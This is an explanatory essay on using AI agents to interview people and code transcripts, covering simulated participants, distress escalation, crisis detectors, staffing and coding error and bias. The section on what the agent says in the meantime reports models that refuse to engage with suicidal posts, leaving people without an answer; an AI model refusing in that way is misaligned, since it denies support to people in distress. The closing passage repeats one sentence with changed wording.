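*InterviewPlayground*, from October 2026, tested whether an interviewing agent's performance with simulated participants predicts its performance with real ones. Each simulated participant has a short persona and 200 invented memories, and is set to low, medium or high on six traits, such as talkativeness and willingness to disclose sensitive information. When the agent asks a question, the software retrieves the five most relevant memories, with some random error if the participant is meant to be forgetful. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then turns them into an answer.

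The researchers paired each of five interviewing agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, with each of three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of generative AI at work. They ran the resulting 15 studies both with simulated participants and with people. Thirty people took part in each study, 450 in total. For each of 12 measures, they calculated the correlation between the simulated and human results.

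The average correlation was 0.86. It was at least 0.74 on ten of the measures, including how much of the interview guide the agent covered, how many leading questions it asked and how long people's answers were. It was lowest for participants' comfort (0.60) and overall experience (0.67), and the simulation predicted lower ratings on both than people gave.

A high correlation means that agents that did better in simulation also tended to do better with people, even if the scores themselves differed. A team can therefore use simulation to choose between two agents, but not to decide whether either is good enough. The researchers had also set the mix of traits in the simulated samples to match what the human participants reported about themselves, and a team that has not yet interviewed anyone would have to guess that mix.

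The transcripts show that repetition was the most common cause of a bad experience in both versions. One person told an agent, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question." With simulation, a team can find and fix this fault before anyone takes part.

Simulated and real participants expressed discomfort differently. Simulated participants tended to tell the agent directly that they did not want to discuss something, and it moved on. Real people often said nothing at the time and reported the uncomfortable question in a survey afterwards, so the agent had no cue to stop probing. Simulation can therefore make an agent look more responsive to discomfort than it is. The researchers also did not simulate hostile participants or people with mental or physical impairments, because these cases are complex, relatively rare and high-stakes. Teams especially need to know how an agent behaves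 with these people.

In the human studies, participants could press a button to report a question, which made the agent change its line of questioning and sent a record to the researchers. Other teams could copy this safeguard, since someone who won't tell an interviewer that a question is upsetting may still press a button.

### Nesta's work with parents

Nesta's undated article *Testing AI-powered interviewers with vulnerable groups* describes how the UK research and innovation foundation prepared to interview parents of young children in London. Nesta wanted to interview perhaps 200 parents instead of the usual 20 to 30, and some might have been through a traumatic birth or postnatal depression. As part of its preparations, it asked people like the intended participants what they thought of the AI interviewer.

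The agent accepted text or voice notes in the language the parent chose. Nesta knew from earlier projects, including one with people who had heat pumps installed, that the agent struggled with vague or confrontational answers. Both the parent and the agent could pause, end or redirect the interview. The agent could give out helpline numbers during the chat, and it flagged worrying responses for a researcher to review.

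Nesta recruited five parents through existing contacts and spoke with each of them online for 45 minutes about a prototype. It asked how they would feel about an AI asking them certain questions, but did not ask them to answer those questions about their own lives. The questions became gradually more personal, from the children's ages, to something that had recently made the parent smile, to stress and experiences of birth. The parents generally saw the agent as a safe and non-judgmental space.

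The test helped with the design but is weak evidence about safety. The five were keen to help shape the tool, and they only imagined being asked about a difficult birth, whereas a real user might answer at midnight with a baby in the next room. Nesta asked for no disclosures, so the test could not show how the agent would handle one.

Meanwhile, the project team and its partners held a workshop to map the possible consequences of using the agent. They identified more than 50, good and bad, and picked out the riskiest. A parent might disclose something painful and become distressed when nothing followed. The agent might miss a danger that a human interviewer would have noticed. Some parents might rush through to collect the reward for taking part, and others might mistake the agent for a support service or a direct line to the services that Nesta's partners run.

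That last misunderstanding can harm someone even if the agent works as its designers intended. If Marta tells the agent that she lost her weekend shifts and it replies that this sounds very unfair, she may reasonably think that somebody will look into it, and so not call her union. A line in the consent form is unlikely to prevent this on its own, because she read it before she had any reason to expect help. Nesta suggests explaining in the interview itself what the agent can and cannot do. The best moment is probably just after a disclosure, when the agent could say that it cannot act on what she has told it and name someone who can. The team can check whether this works by asking mock participants after a rehearsal what they expect to happen next.

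Nesta planned to test a second prototype together with an academic ethics board. The tests would include mock interviews, safeguarding drills, silent and repetitive participants, and a search for loops in which the agent gets stuck. Nesta also planned to walk through every possible response path, which is feasible for a fixed questionnaire but not for an agent that words its own follow-ups.

Nesta audits the interviews monthly and checks what share of the flagged responses a person has reviewed. This shows whether staff are keeping up with the flags, and it may improve the next month's interviews. It doesn't cover disclosures that the software never flagged. Helping someone in danger requires a separate procedure, because a monthly audit is much too slow.

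### An escalation procedure

Escalation means passing an interview or a decision from the agent to a person when it meets a set condition. Protocols for human interviewers are a good starting point. King's College London's *Protocol in relation to dealing with distress in research* (2023) asks researchers who work alone to have a colleague on call. It also asks for a second way of reaching the participant, because distress is harder to notice by phone or online. Haigh and Witham's *Distress Protocol for qualitative data collection* starts from signs such as uncontrolled crying and shaking. A text-based agent can't detect either, so its triggers have to be what participants write, which buttons they press and when they stop replying.

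For the home-care study, the procedure might look like this:

| Trigger | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| The participant says the subject is upsetting, reports a question or goes quiet after a painful answer | Offers a break, another subject or an end to the interview | A researcher reads the transcript the next working day |
| She describes a past crisis or serious distress, but no present danger | Acknowledges it, gives the number of a support service and asks whether she would like a call | The person on duty reads the exchange the same day and calls if she wants it |
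| She mentions current thoughts of suicide, violence at home or a serious risk to someone else | Stops the research questions, shows a message that a clinician has approved and sends an alert | The person on duty calls within 15 minutes and can consult a clinician |
| Someone is in immediate danger | Tells her to call the emergency number and alerts the whole team | The first person free calls her and decides whether to contact the emergency services |

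Responding to distress within 15 minutes is demanding but possible. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* describes a study that monitored participants by phone survey from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. Investigators contacted the participant within 15 minutes of an automatic alert and called the participant's parents if nobody replied.

Experts would allow more time. For their *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) surveyed scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people who had been suicidal. About 94 percent agreed that a team should respond to a sign of imminent risk within 24 hours, and 72 percent that it should respond within 12. They thought automated messages were enough at low or moderate risk, but at high risk 94 percent wanted a researcher to contact the participant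 directly. Those limits were for phone surveys. An interviewing agent should meet a stricter limit, because its question may have prompted the disclosure and the participant may still be waiting for a reply.

*SIMON*, a study of suicidal thoughts, did not respond to participants in real time, partly because experts disagree on how to determine someone's current level of risk, and partly because data arrived only when a phone had Wi-Fi. Instead, it repeatedly gave participants helpline numbers. Only the first reason applies to an interviewing agent, which is online throughout. Responding to everything would also be a mistake. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* warns that contacting people after every report of self-injury may discourage them from reporting it, so the second row of the table leaves the call up to the participant.

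An agent should never decide to break confidentiality. The home-care study's consent form has two exceptions, danger to life and a legal duty, and a person has to judge whether either applies. Laws on reporting abuse and neglect vary, so the team should find out in advance which ones apply to its researchers. King's College London advises contacting family, friends or a support service if a participant does not seem safe to leave alone, and the emergency services if the risk is immediate. But if a woman has just described violence at home, calling her family could put her in more danger.

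Deciding whether to call the emergency services is also difficult. The experts Nock and colleagues consulted split evenly on whether to request a wellness check, and some pointed out that police visits more often lead to force and death for people from racial and ethnic minorities. Unless a delay would be dangerous, the person on duty should talk to the participant first, explain what they intend to share and with whom, and pass on only the information the helper needs.

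The team needs a phone number to call a participant in distress, but this conflicts with the data protection aim of collecting as little personal data as possible. In an anonymous study, the team can offer only automated advice. One solution is to ask each participant for a number, a safe time to call and one trusted contact, and to store these in a separate file that only the person on duty may open.

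### What the agent says in the meantime

Even a fast team leaves the agent alone with the participant for several minutes. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models respond to social media posts about suicide and self-harm. Without further instructions, some models often refused to engage, which leaves a person asking for support with no answer. More often, the responses overlooked what the person had disclosed. On posts from a Reddit support forum, between 18 and 64 percent of responses contained at least one risky element, depending on the model.

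Labeling these posts as suicidal made the models more willing to engage, but four models' responses became riskier and no model's became significantly safer. A protocol developed with clinicians reduced the risk in 22 of 24 comparisons across models and datasets. An interviewing agent therefore needs instructions on what to say as well as a warning from a detector. The study covered only replies to single messages, which another AI model judged, and longer conversations may be harder. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that the model it tested appeared to withdraw as users disclosed more risk factors.

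A fixed message avoids some of this uncertainty. The agents in Mohammadi and colleagues' study could stop the interview, show a prepared message that pointed to human or emergency support, and flag the session for review. Among the interviews with volunteers in Iran, 107 ended normally and six ended in a safety stop. Psychologists who read the transcripts still had concerns about how the agent handled a crisis in two interviews. The researchers recorded the messages and flags, but not how quickly anyone responded or whether any clinical follow-up took place. A team needs to log response times and follow-up to know whether its procedure worked.

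For the third row of the table, the message might read:

> Thank you for telling me. I am an AI and I can't get help for you myself. I have alerted [name], a researcher, who will call you within 15 minutes. If you think you might act on these thoughts before then, please call [number] now. We can stop the interview here. You can keep writing to me while you wait, and I won't ask any more research questions.

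Every part of this message has to be true when the participant reads it. If nobody is on duty until morning, the message has to say what time someone will be and give a helpline that is open all night.

### Keyword scans and model-based detection

The procedure starts only if the disclosure is detected. Nesta plans to use a simple text scan that flags messages containing high-risk language, such as references to self-harm or domestic violence. The scan costs little to run, and anyone can read the word list to see what it will flag. The alternative is a model that classifies the text.

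A language model is not automatically better than a word list at detecting suicide-related language. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) compared a word list with GPT-4o mini on 171,468 pieces of text that 22 teenagers had typed on their phones. Each method caught 86 percent of the suicide-related entries, but 57 percent of the list's alarms were correct, compared with 36 percent of the model's. The researchers had adapted the list to young people's slang, and lists made for other groups did worse. GPT-4o mini was also a small and old model by 2026. Both methods had difficulty identifying what the words meant, and about a fifth of the suicide-related entries were jokes or exaggeration.

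Specialized models can do much better, at least on simulated messages. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, evaluated a filter made by the health company Verily, where most of them work. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about a crisis, it missed 9 crises and raised 7 false alarms. OpenAI's general moderation tool raised one false alarm but missed 523 of the 900 crises. But most of the simulated crisis messages stated the danger outright. On 794 messages written by people, Verily's filter still caught 98 percent of crises but wrongly flagged 14 percent of the other messages.

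These rates are for single messages, but an interview contains many. If each of 30 harmless answers independently had a 0.8 percent chance of setting off an alarm, about 21 percent of harmless interviews would set off at least one. A team should therefore test its detector on whole interviews.

The detector also needs to read an answer together with what came before it. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested more than 40 models on Chinese group chats, and most did noticeably worse when they were given only the suspicious message. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who had explained a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the chatbot understood it but the safety classifier missed it.

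That chatbot was Ash, a mental health product from Slingshot AI, which ran the study. In 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed, and Ash had given crisis information in 77 of them. This is a good argument for using two detectors that work differently, but each adds its own false alarms.

### What the alarms mean for staffing

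Suppose 2,000 care workers take part, and 2 percent of the interviews, or 40, contain a disclosure that needs follow-up. A detector that catches 90 percent of them finds 36 and misses 4. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 1,960 interviews, it raises 98 false alarms. Staff must then review 134 interviews, and only about one in four contains a real disclosure. The share is this low because disclosures are rare, even though the detector is fairly accurate.

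Making the detector more or less sensitive changes who bears the cost:

| Invented detector | Found | Missed | False alarms | Cases to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 28 | 12 | 20 | 48 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 36 | 4 | 98 | 134 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 15% | 38 | 2 | 294 | 332 |

The third detector finds two more people in need of help than the second, but it requires 198 more reviews. Slingshot AI faced the same choice in its audit. Of the 276 conversations from September 2025 that its clinicians reviewed, 231 contained nothing relevant. The company raised the threshold for the December sample because its clinicians could not keep reviewing so many false alarms. It had some grounds for this, since the clinicians had found no failures among the September conversations below the new threshold. If a team raises its threshold without such a check,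 the number of disclosures it misses depends on its staff budget.

The number of staff needed to respond to alarms depends on the pace of invitations as well as the number of interviews. If each of the 134 cases takes 20 minutes to read and each real one takes another 90 minutes of calls and follow-up, the work comes to about 100 hours. Spread over ten weeks, that is about 13 alarms a week, which a small team can manage. If all 2,000 interviews take place in one weekend, an alarm arrives about every 20 minutes, and two people would need to be on duty at all times.

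The four missed disclosures are among the 1,866 interviews that raised no alarm. Reading a random 10 percent of these interviews would give the team only about a one in three chance of finding even one disclosure. Researchers in the home-care study promised to read every interview within two weeks, which would take more than 300 hours at ten minutes each. This would probably uncover all four disclosures, but possibly not until two weeks after the interview, which may be too late.

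Nights are harder still to cover. Care workers who finish late may like talking to an agent at 11 p.m., but Bloom and colleagues found that suicide-related text was most frequent between midnight and 6 a.m. Their participants were teenagers at high risk, so the pattern may not hold for care workers. Even without that pattern, if a quarter of the interviews took place between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., there would be about 34 alarms in those hours, nine of them real. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time staff, and those on the night shift would spend most of it waiting.

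Nock and colleagues accept that some teams cannot monitor responses overnight, provided they respond within 12 hours. A team could instead close the interview at 9 p.m., which is safer but excludes many of the shift workers the study is about. A reasonable compromise is to keep it open late two evenings a week, with someone on duty until the last participant has finished.

### Who should interview about sensitive subjects

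Many ethical decisions about an interview can wait a day, such as whether to keep a passage about Marta's colleague. Others have to be made during the interview, because a later review can find a mistake but cannot undo it. Someone has to judge at the time whether a silence means that Marta is thinking or crying, whether to ask the next question, whether her husband is listening, and whether she is too confused or drunk to agree to continue.

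*Being a quantitative interviewer* describes an extreme case in which an interviewer called a participant who had tried to kill themselves five minutes earlier. The interviewer then phoned the research team and followed the procedure in the study manual. An agent could follow the same manual, but it would have to hand the participant over to someone who was not yet part of the conversation.

The argument for using agents anyway is mainly that they improve access. Nesta's *Can AI drive innovation in qualitative research?* reports almost 200 AI-led interviews within weeks. It argues that agents could reach people who don't speak English, as well as supermarket workers and teaching assistants who cannot spare an hour. Some participants felt less pressure and judgment than with a person, as did some in the study by Zhang and colleagues. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, most respondents said they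 were at least as comfortable discussing money, crime and violence with an AI, although the numbers were small. If the alternative to an agent is no interview, failing to record these people's experiences is also a harm. Human interviewers don't detect distress reliably either. Nelson and colleagues cite research in which even clinicians identified psychiatric crises only slightly better than chance.

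But the comfort that makes people more willing to disclose to an agent also creates more need for a response that the agent cannot provide. In *Women living with HIV face intersectional stigma*, a study in West Bengal, the researcher checked for distress throughout each interview and spent time with the woman afterwards, and staff followed up for as long as a week. Nobody needed the formal distress protocol. Perhaps nobody would have needed it with an agent either, but using an agent would have removed the ordinary care and left only the protocol. The gain in access may also be smaller than it looks from the number of interviews, since Nesta found that one human-led interview could produce as many valuable insights as dozens of AI-led ones.

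"Sensitive" is too broad a category for deciding whether an agent should conduct an interview. Questions about debt or weight may embarrass people, but they seldom lead to an emergency, and an agent may suit them well. A study that asks about suicide, domestic violence or recent trauma should have a human interviewer by default. If 30 percent of 200 such interviews contain a disclosure that needs follow-up, a detector that catches 90 percent of these disclosures will miss six people, more than in the home-care study, which had 2,000 participants.

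A human interviewer and software can also share an interview. In the survey for *Exposure to wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, trained interviewers handed over a tablet for the most private questions and stayed to watch for distress. The software then locked the answers so that the interviewer could not see them. An AI agent could run on the tablet in the same way. Alternatively, a human can conduct the interview while an AI suggests follow-up questions, as GPT-4o did in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026). The 17 interviewers in that study worried about divided attention and about who would be responsible if a suggested question hurt someone.

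Using an agent for the home-care study is defensible as long as participants can choose a human interviewer instead. They should also be able to switch partway through, because a participant like Marta may not realize she would rather talk to a person until the agent asks about something she doesn't want to tell a machine.

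## Coding transcripts with agents and measuring the errors

If 2,000 home-care workers each give 30 answers in their interviews, the team has 60,000 passages to code. A person who codes one a minute needs about 1,000 hours for a single pass. An analysis agent could finish overnight, but it will mislabel some passages. The harm from those errors depends on what the team wants the codes for and which workers' answers the agent mislabels.

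### Applying an existing codebook

The simpler case is deductive coding, in which the team has already written the codebook. A typical pipeline works as follows:

1. The software splits each transcript into passages, usually one question with its answer.
2. For each passage, it sends the model a prompt containing the definition of a code, rules about what to exclude and a few coded examples.
3. The model returns a yes or no, the words it relied on and a short reason.
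4. The software checks that those words occur in the passage and stores the label with the prompt and the model version.
5. People read a sample of the results, tighten the definitions and run the coding again.

*Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* leaves people to define the codes, interpret them and settle disputes. An agent needs more detailed definitions than a human colleague would. For the code "lost shifts," for example, the team has to write down whether a voluntarily swapped shift counts.

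Splitting a transcript is an interpretive decision. If the software sends one answer at a time, the model receives Marta's "very good about it" without the new schedule, and could reasonably label it "supportive manager". *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on texts from education, law, sociology and medicine. The model coded short excerpts more accurately than long ones, and the paper suggests cutting data into chunks of one or two sentences. Chunks that short would separate Marta's praise from her lost shifts. A safer approach is to send the surrounding exchange as context but ask for a label on only one passage, after checking on practice transcripts that the model still codes accurately with the extra text.

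A model may also label the same passage differently on a second run. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) ran four models twice on the same messages from teachers. Depending on the model, between 71 and 99 percent of messages received exactly the same codes both times. Some teams run the coding several times and keep the most common label, which removes random variation but not a mistake the model makes every time.

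### Developing codes from the text

When there is no codebook, the agent has to propose codes as it reads, which researchers call open coding. CentaurTA Studio, a system that Wang, Huang and Dragut (2026), in *CentaurTA Studio*, describe, divides this work among several agents and a human expert:

1. The software takes a small batch of sentences, together with a description of the study.
2. An "actor" agent proposes codes and ties each one to an exact quotation.
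3. A "critic" agent with its own prompt accepts or rejects each code.
4. A simulated reviewer, also a language model, drafts feedback with reasons.
5. A human expert confirms or changes the feedback, and the system discards anything the expert has not confirmed.
6. A "prompt optimizer" condenses the confirmed feedback into general principles and adds them to the actor's and critic's prompts, where the expert can read and edit them.
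7. The next batch goes through the same loop. The software scores the output against a checklist and uses the score to decide when to stop.

A second loop then groups the codes into themes, each with a definition, a list of supporting codes and a rationale.

Suppose the actor labels Marta's answer "supportive manager" and the expert changes it to "sick leave at a price." The optimizer might add the principle that praise for a manager should be read together with what happened to the worker's schedule. From then on, that principle affects every transcript. This is the system's main attraction, but one badly worded principle can also distort thousands of codes, so the list of principles deserves more attention than any single label.

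Wang and colleagues tested the open-coding loop on twelve reflective texts by Chinese undergraduates and removed one part at a time:

| Version | Score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90% | 25 |
| No feedback | 81% | 3 |
| Expert feedback without simulated drafts | 90% | 42 |
| Simulated feedback without an expert | 85% | 7 |
| No prompt updates | 92% | 180 |
| No critic | 87% | 23 |
| No early stopping | 88% | 75 |

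The expert's contribution raised the score by about five points over simulated feedback alone. The simulated drafts saved 17 minutes without changing the score, although an expert who sees a draft verdict first may be more inclined to accept it. The prompt updates saved a lot of time but did not improve quality, since the version without them scored highest.

These scores are the share of checklist rules that the output satisfied, as judged by another language model, so a score of 90 percent does not mean that 90 percent of the codes were right. Seven of the eighteen rules for open coding concern format and language, and a code such as "Supportive manager" could pass all seven whether or not it fit the transcript. When a human expert judged 300 of the same outputs, the expert and the model agreed least on the subject-specific rules, which social researchers care about most.

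### A coding agent under close direction

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, from November 2026, describes a more hands-on method. The agent Claude Opus 5 helped code 154 written survey answers in which software developers explained how they would like to work with a coding agent.

Lutz Prechelt, one of the three researchers, first coded about a third of the answers by hand, defined six families of codes, and wrote memos on his conventions and on what to look for. He then worked with the agent in eight rounds. In each round, he set a task, such as merging overlapping codes or applying the codebook to unread answers. The agent searched the material and wrote a document of 300 to 700 lines with observations and proposed changes. Prechelt spent one to three hours writing his decisions into the document, and the agent then carried them out in a database that logged every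 change.

The researchers published the prompts and review documents from all eight rounds, so a reader can follow how a code developed, which was not possible with Baltes and colleagues' codebook versions. Because of the order of work, Prechelt also knew a good part of the material before the agent proposed anything, an advantage that an expert in CentaurTA's loop may lack.

The agent sometimes marked too long or too short a stretch of text, and it sometimes applied codes too readily. While writing the article, the researchers noticed that it had overused the codes for personal preferences, so they added the last round to tighten them. They did not routinely check individual codings. They judged the result good enough to show which views exist among developers, but not to count how many developers hold each view. That limit is sensible, but the article does not fully keep to it, because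 it ranks several codes by how often they occur. The researchers also believe the process was several times faster than manual coding, though they did not time a comparison, and they describe the process as exhausting for the user.

### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

A team that does want to count needs to know how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a person and an agent each decide whether the code "lost shifts" applies to 200 passages:

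| | Human marks it | Human does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent marks it | 20 | 20 |
| Agent does not | 10 | 150 |

Precision is the share of the agent's marks that the human also made, here 20 of 40, or 50 percent. Recall is the share of the human's marks that the agent found, 20 of 30, or 67 percent. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure:

F1 = 2 × (0.50 × 0.67) / (0.50 + 0.67) ≈ 0.57

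The two coders agree on 170 of the 200 passages, or 85 percent, but an agent that never used the code would also agree with the human on 170 passages. When a code is rare, most of the agreement comes from passages where nobody would expect to find it.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often the coders would agree by chance. The human marks 15 percent of passages and the agent 20 percent. If both scattered their marks at random, they would both mark 3 percent of passages (0.15 × 0.20) and both leave 68 percent unmarked (0.85 × 0.80). Chance agreement is therefore 71 percent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

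κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

The agent that never used the code would have a kappa of zero. By a common convention, a kappa of 0.61 or higher counts as substantial agreement, so 0.48 is moderate at best.

Which measure matters most depends on how the team will use the coding. If the team wants the agent to find passages for a person to read, recall matters most, because the reader can discard the 20 unwanted passages but will never see the 10 missing ones. If the team wants to report how common lost shifts are, the two kinds of error only partly cancel out, so the agent's figure is 20 percent instead of 15.

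### When AI coders agree with each other

Human teams often have two people code independently, discuss their differences and ask a third to decide. Several systems imitate this with AI agents. Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, tested this with six small open models on transcripts of online mathematics tutoring, using a codebook of eight codes. They gave the agents personas, such as assertive or empathetic, and varied the randomness of the models' output. Across more than 77,000 coding decisions, a single agent was at least as accurate as the group's consensus in most conditions. Mixing personas delayed consensus in four of the six models without making it reliably more accurate.

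One likely reason is that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and Mitchell's two GPT-4o mini coders agreed with each other at a kappa above 0.85 on every code, which would be high for many human teams. But their F1 against human labels averaged only 0.68, and it was 0.31 for one code.

Their agents discussed each conflict for up to three rounds. If they agreed, they wrote a new rule for similar cases. Afterwards, they recoded everything with the discussions in the prompt. The recoding was more accurate for codes whose discussions had been long and had often ended without agreement. Kim and Mitchell think arguing over borderline cases clarifies what a code does and does not cover. The result is a correlation across only twenty codes, so it is weak support for making agents argue, but it suggests that forcing them to agree gains little.

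Disagreement between agents may be more useful for deciding what people should read. *Disagreement as Data* (Tajik, Simon and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of nearly 10,000 pairs of agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025. In 23 percent of pairs, the agents chose the same label for noticeably different reasons. People who examined a selection of these cases found that a single code often covered several distinct things, which gave them grounds to revise the codebook.

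But a team that reads only the disputed passages will miss the errors that its agents share. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three AI coders gave identical codes to 445 of 756 student answers, and the researchers accepted those codes directly, including any mistakes all three coders shared. A fourth model, Claude Fable 5, settled the rest. The researchers point out that agreement among the coders shows that the coding is reliable, not that it is valid.

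### When agreement with people is the wrong test

Human coders can share a mistake too. Liu and colleagues had three trained people and five models apply a codebook of 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had written to an AI platform. They measured overlap by dividing the number of codes both coders assigned by the number at least one of them assigned. The average overlap was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. Most studies would have concluded from these figures that the models coded worse than the people.

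Liu and colleagues then gave 855 pairs of codings to an education researcher who had not taken part and did not know who or what had produced each one. When one coding came from a person and the other from a model, the expert preferred the person's 51.5 percent of the time and the model's 48.5 percent, a difference well within chance. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and two of them placed above two of the three people. For several codes, the expert rejected a reading that the human coders had agreed on. This was one expert's judgment, and another might have preferred different readings. Still, the comparison is good evidence that low agreement with people does not by itself show that a model codes badly.

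Even a blind expert comparison is the wrong test for reflexive thematic analysis, which does not seek a single correct coding. If an agent doesn't apply the code "sick leave at a price" where the analyst does, kappa falls, but that doesn't show whether the code is good. The analyst could raise kappa by replacing the code with "mentions the schedule," which anyone can apply but which explains much less. A team that keeps adjusting an agent's prompt to improve agreement pushes the analysis toward codes that are easier to apply but explain less.

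### How errors differ by type of code

In measurement studies, an average across all codes can hide serious weaknesses in a few of them. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in 46 configurations in April 2026. The data were 150 texts in which an invented refugee describes needs that the assistance in a camp has not met. Two experienced coders assigned each text one main need from nine categories, and a lead researcher decided the 5 percent on which they disagreed. Each model coded every text seven times, and the researchers kept its most common answer.

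They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The usual threshold for reliable coding is 0.80, and 32 of the 46 configurations reached it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.92. Reasoning before answering helped some models much more than others. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.65 to 0.84, but Claude Opus 4.6 only from 0.82 to 0.85.

Marston and colleagues then looked at individual needs in the results of 14 reliable models:

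| Need | Models that found it difficult, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | 13 |
| Income | 11 |
| Water, sanitation and hygiene | 10 |
| Education | 7 |
| Food | 6 |
| Medical treatment | 3 |

They attribute this to how people talk. Someone who is hungry usually says so, but someone who is afraid of a neighbor or a guard may only describe what happened one night. Similarly, when refugees described being refused a service because of who they were, six of the models tended to code the service and miss the discrimination. However, that finding rests on only 19 texts, and as few as three texts separated a "strong" model from a "weak" one. No model was strong at using the category "other," so unforeseen needs tended to end up in the nearest familiar category. Some weaker models coded texts as education merely because they mentioned children.

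Codes that people find hard to agree on tend to be hard for models too, as *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (2026) found with seven models.

GPT-oss-120b, which an organization can run on its own servers, reached an alpha of 0.88, as good as several commercial models. However, it was among the six models that were weak on the discrimination code, so a team that chose it for privacy would need to check that code with particular care.

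Marston and colleagues recommend spot checks for food and medical treatment, and systematic human review for safety, discrimination, income and water. This is sensible but incomplete, because someone who reads every text coded as "safety" will find the ones that were wrongly included, but will miss a frightened person's answer that the model coded as "food." Marston and colleagues recognize that such errors can happen, and finding them requires also reading some of the texts in the supposedly easy categories.

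The overall figures are probably close to a best case. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also wrote the texts, all in English. Real interviews are messier, particularly after translation. The study came from the makers of KoboToolbox, a data collection platform that offers AI coding, though they reported poor results as well as good ones.

### When errors depend on who is speaking

The most important evidence on coding errors comes from much older models. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) used 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and local Bangladeshis in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh. Interviewers asked parents about their hopes for their eldest child. A typical interview had about a dozen short answers.

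Trained sociologists read some of the transcripts closely, developed a set of codes from them and coded 789 interviews. They distinguished ambitions, which are concrete goals such as becoming a doctor, from aspirations, which are values such as living with dignity. Other codes covered what parents knew and could do to help the child. The study analyzed 19 codes in all.

Ashwin and colleagues gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, all obsolete by late 2026. The prompt for each code contained a detailed definition and four worked examples with reasons. The prompt for religious aspirations, for instance, excluded anything the child was already doing, because that was not a hope for the future. The models worked from machine translations into English.

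For comparison, the researchers used iQual, a method that trains a small statistical classifier for each code on the sociologists' own coding. They judged every method on human-coded interviews that they had kept out of iQual's training:

| Method | Average F1 | Labels that matched the sociologists |
|---|---|---|
| iQual | 0.54 | 96.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.41 | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 | 0.29 | 85.4% |
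| Llama 2, chat version | 0.27 | 85.1% |

As with the 200 passages, the matching labels look impressive because most codes are rare. The language models also applied most codes too often, and some much more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo found them about three times as often. Anyone relying on its coding would have seriously underestimated how much religion figured in these parents' hopes.

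Errors like these do less damage if they are spread evenly across people. Ashwin and colleagues therefore checked whether each model's errors were related to the parent's refugee status, sex, age, education, household income, experience of trauma and other characteristics. For iQual, they found a relationship in only one of the 19 codes, about what chance would produce at the usual 5 percent threshold. For the language models, they found strong evidence of a relationship in many of the codes.

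This changed the findings. In the sociologists' coding, refugees were significantly more likely than their hosts to have low educational ambitions for their child. In GPT-3.5 Turbo's coding, refugees were less likely to have low ambitions, but the difference was not significant. The model's coding also showed parents having low ambitions significantly more often when the eldest child was a boy, but there was no evidence of this in the human coding. A charity planning school programs from the model's results might have overlooked the refugees and concentrated on the boys.

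Ashwin and colleagues attribute the problem to training data that hardly includes people like these parents, which leaves the models relying on preconceptions learned elsewhere. The translations may also have contributed. Ashwin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in the journal version.

They argue that since a team needs good human coding to find out whether a model is biased, it may as well use that coding to train a small classifier. This was persuasive with the models of 2023, because iQual was more accurate and less biased. It is less persuasive now that models code much better, and many studies do not have the hundreds of human-coded interviews that a small classifier may need. But the warning about bias still applies to newer models. A model can be right 93 percent of the time and still make most of its mistakes with one group of people, and only a comparison by group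 would reveal this.

### Correcting the count with a human-coded sample

An agent can create a false difference between groups if it misses more mentions of a topic in one group than in the other. Suppose 500 home-care workers with permanent contracts and 500 with temporary ones are asked about the last time they were ill. In both groups, 40 percent mention losing shifts, but the temporary workers put it more cautiously because their manager can let them go. The agent detects 90 percent of the mentions by permanent workers and 70 percent of those by temporary workers, and it never marks a passage that doesn't mention losing shifts. It would therefore report that 36 percent of permanent workers and 28 percent of temporary workers mentioned losing shifts.

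The agent will report that 36 percent of permanent workers and 28 percent of temporary workers lost shifts. The agent's errors account for the entire 8-point gap, which suggests that temporary workers, who have the least security, are treated better. The agent's recall across both groups is 80 percent, high enough that an overall check would not reveal the problem. The gap would be statistically significant on a standard test, and interviewing more people would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

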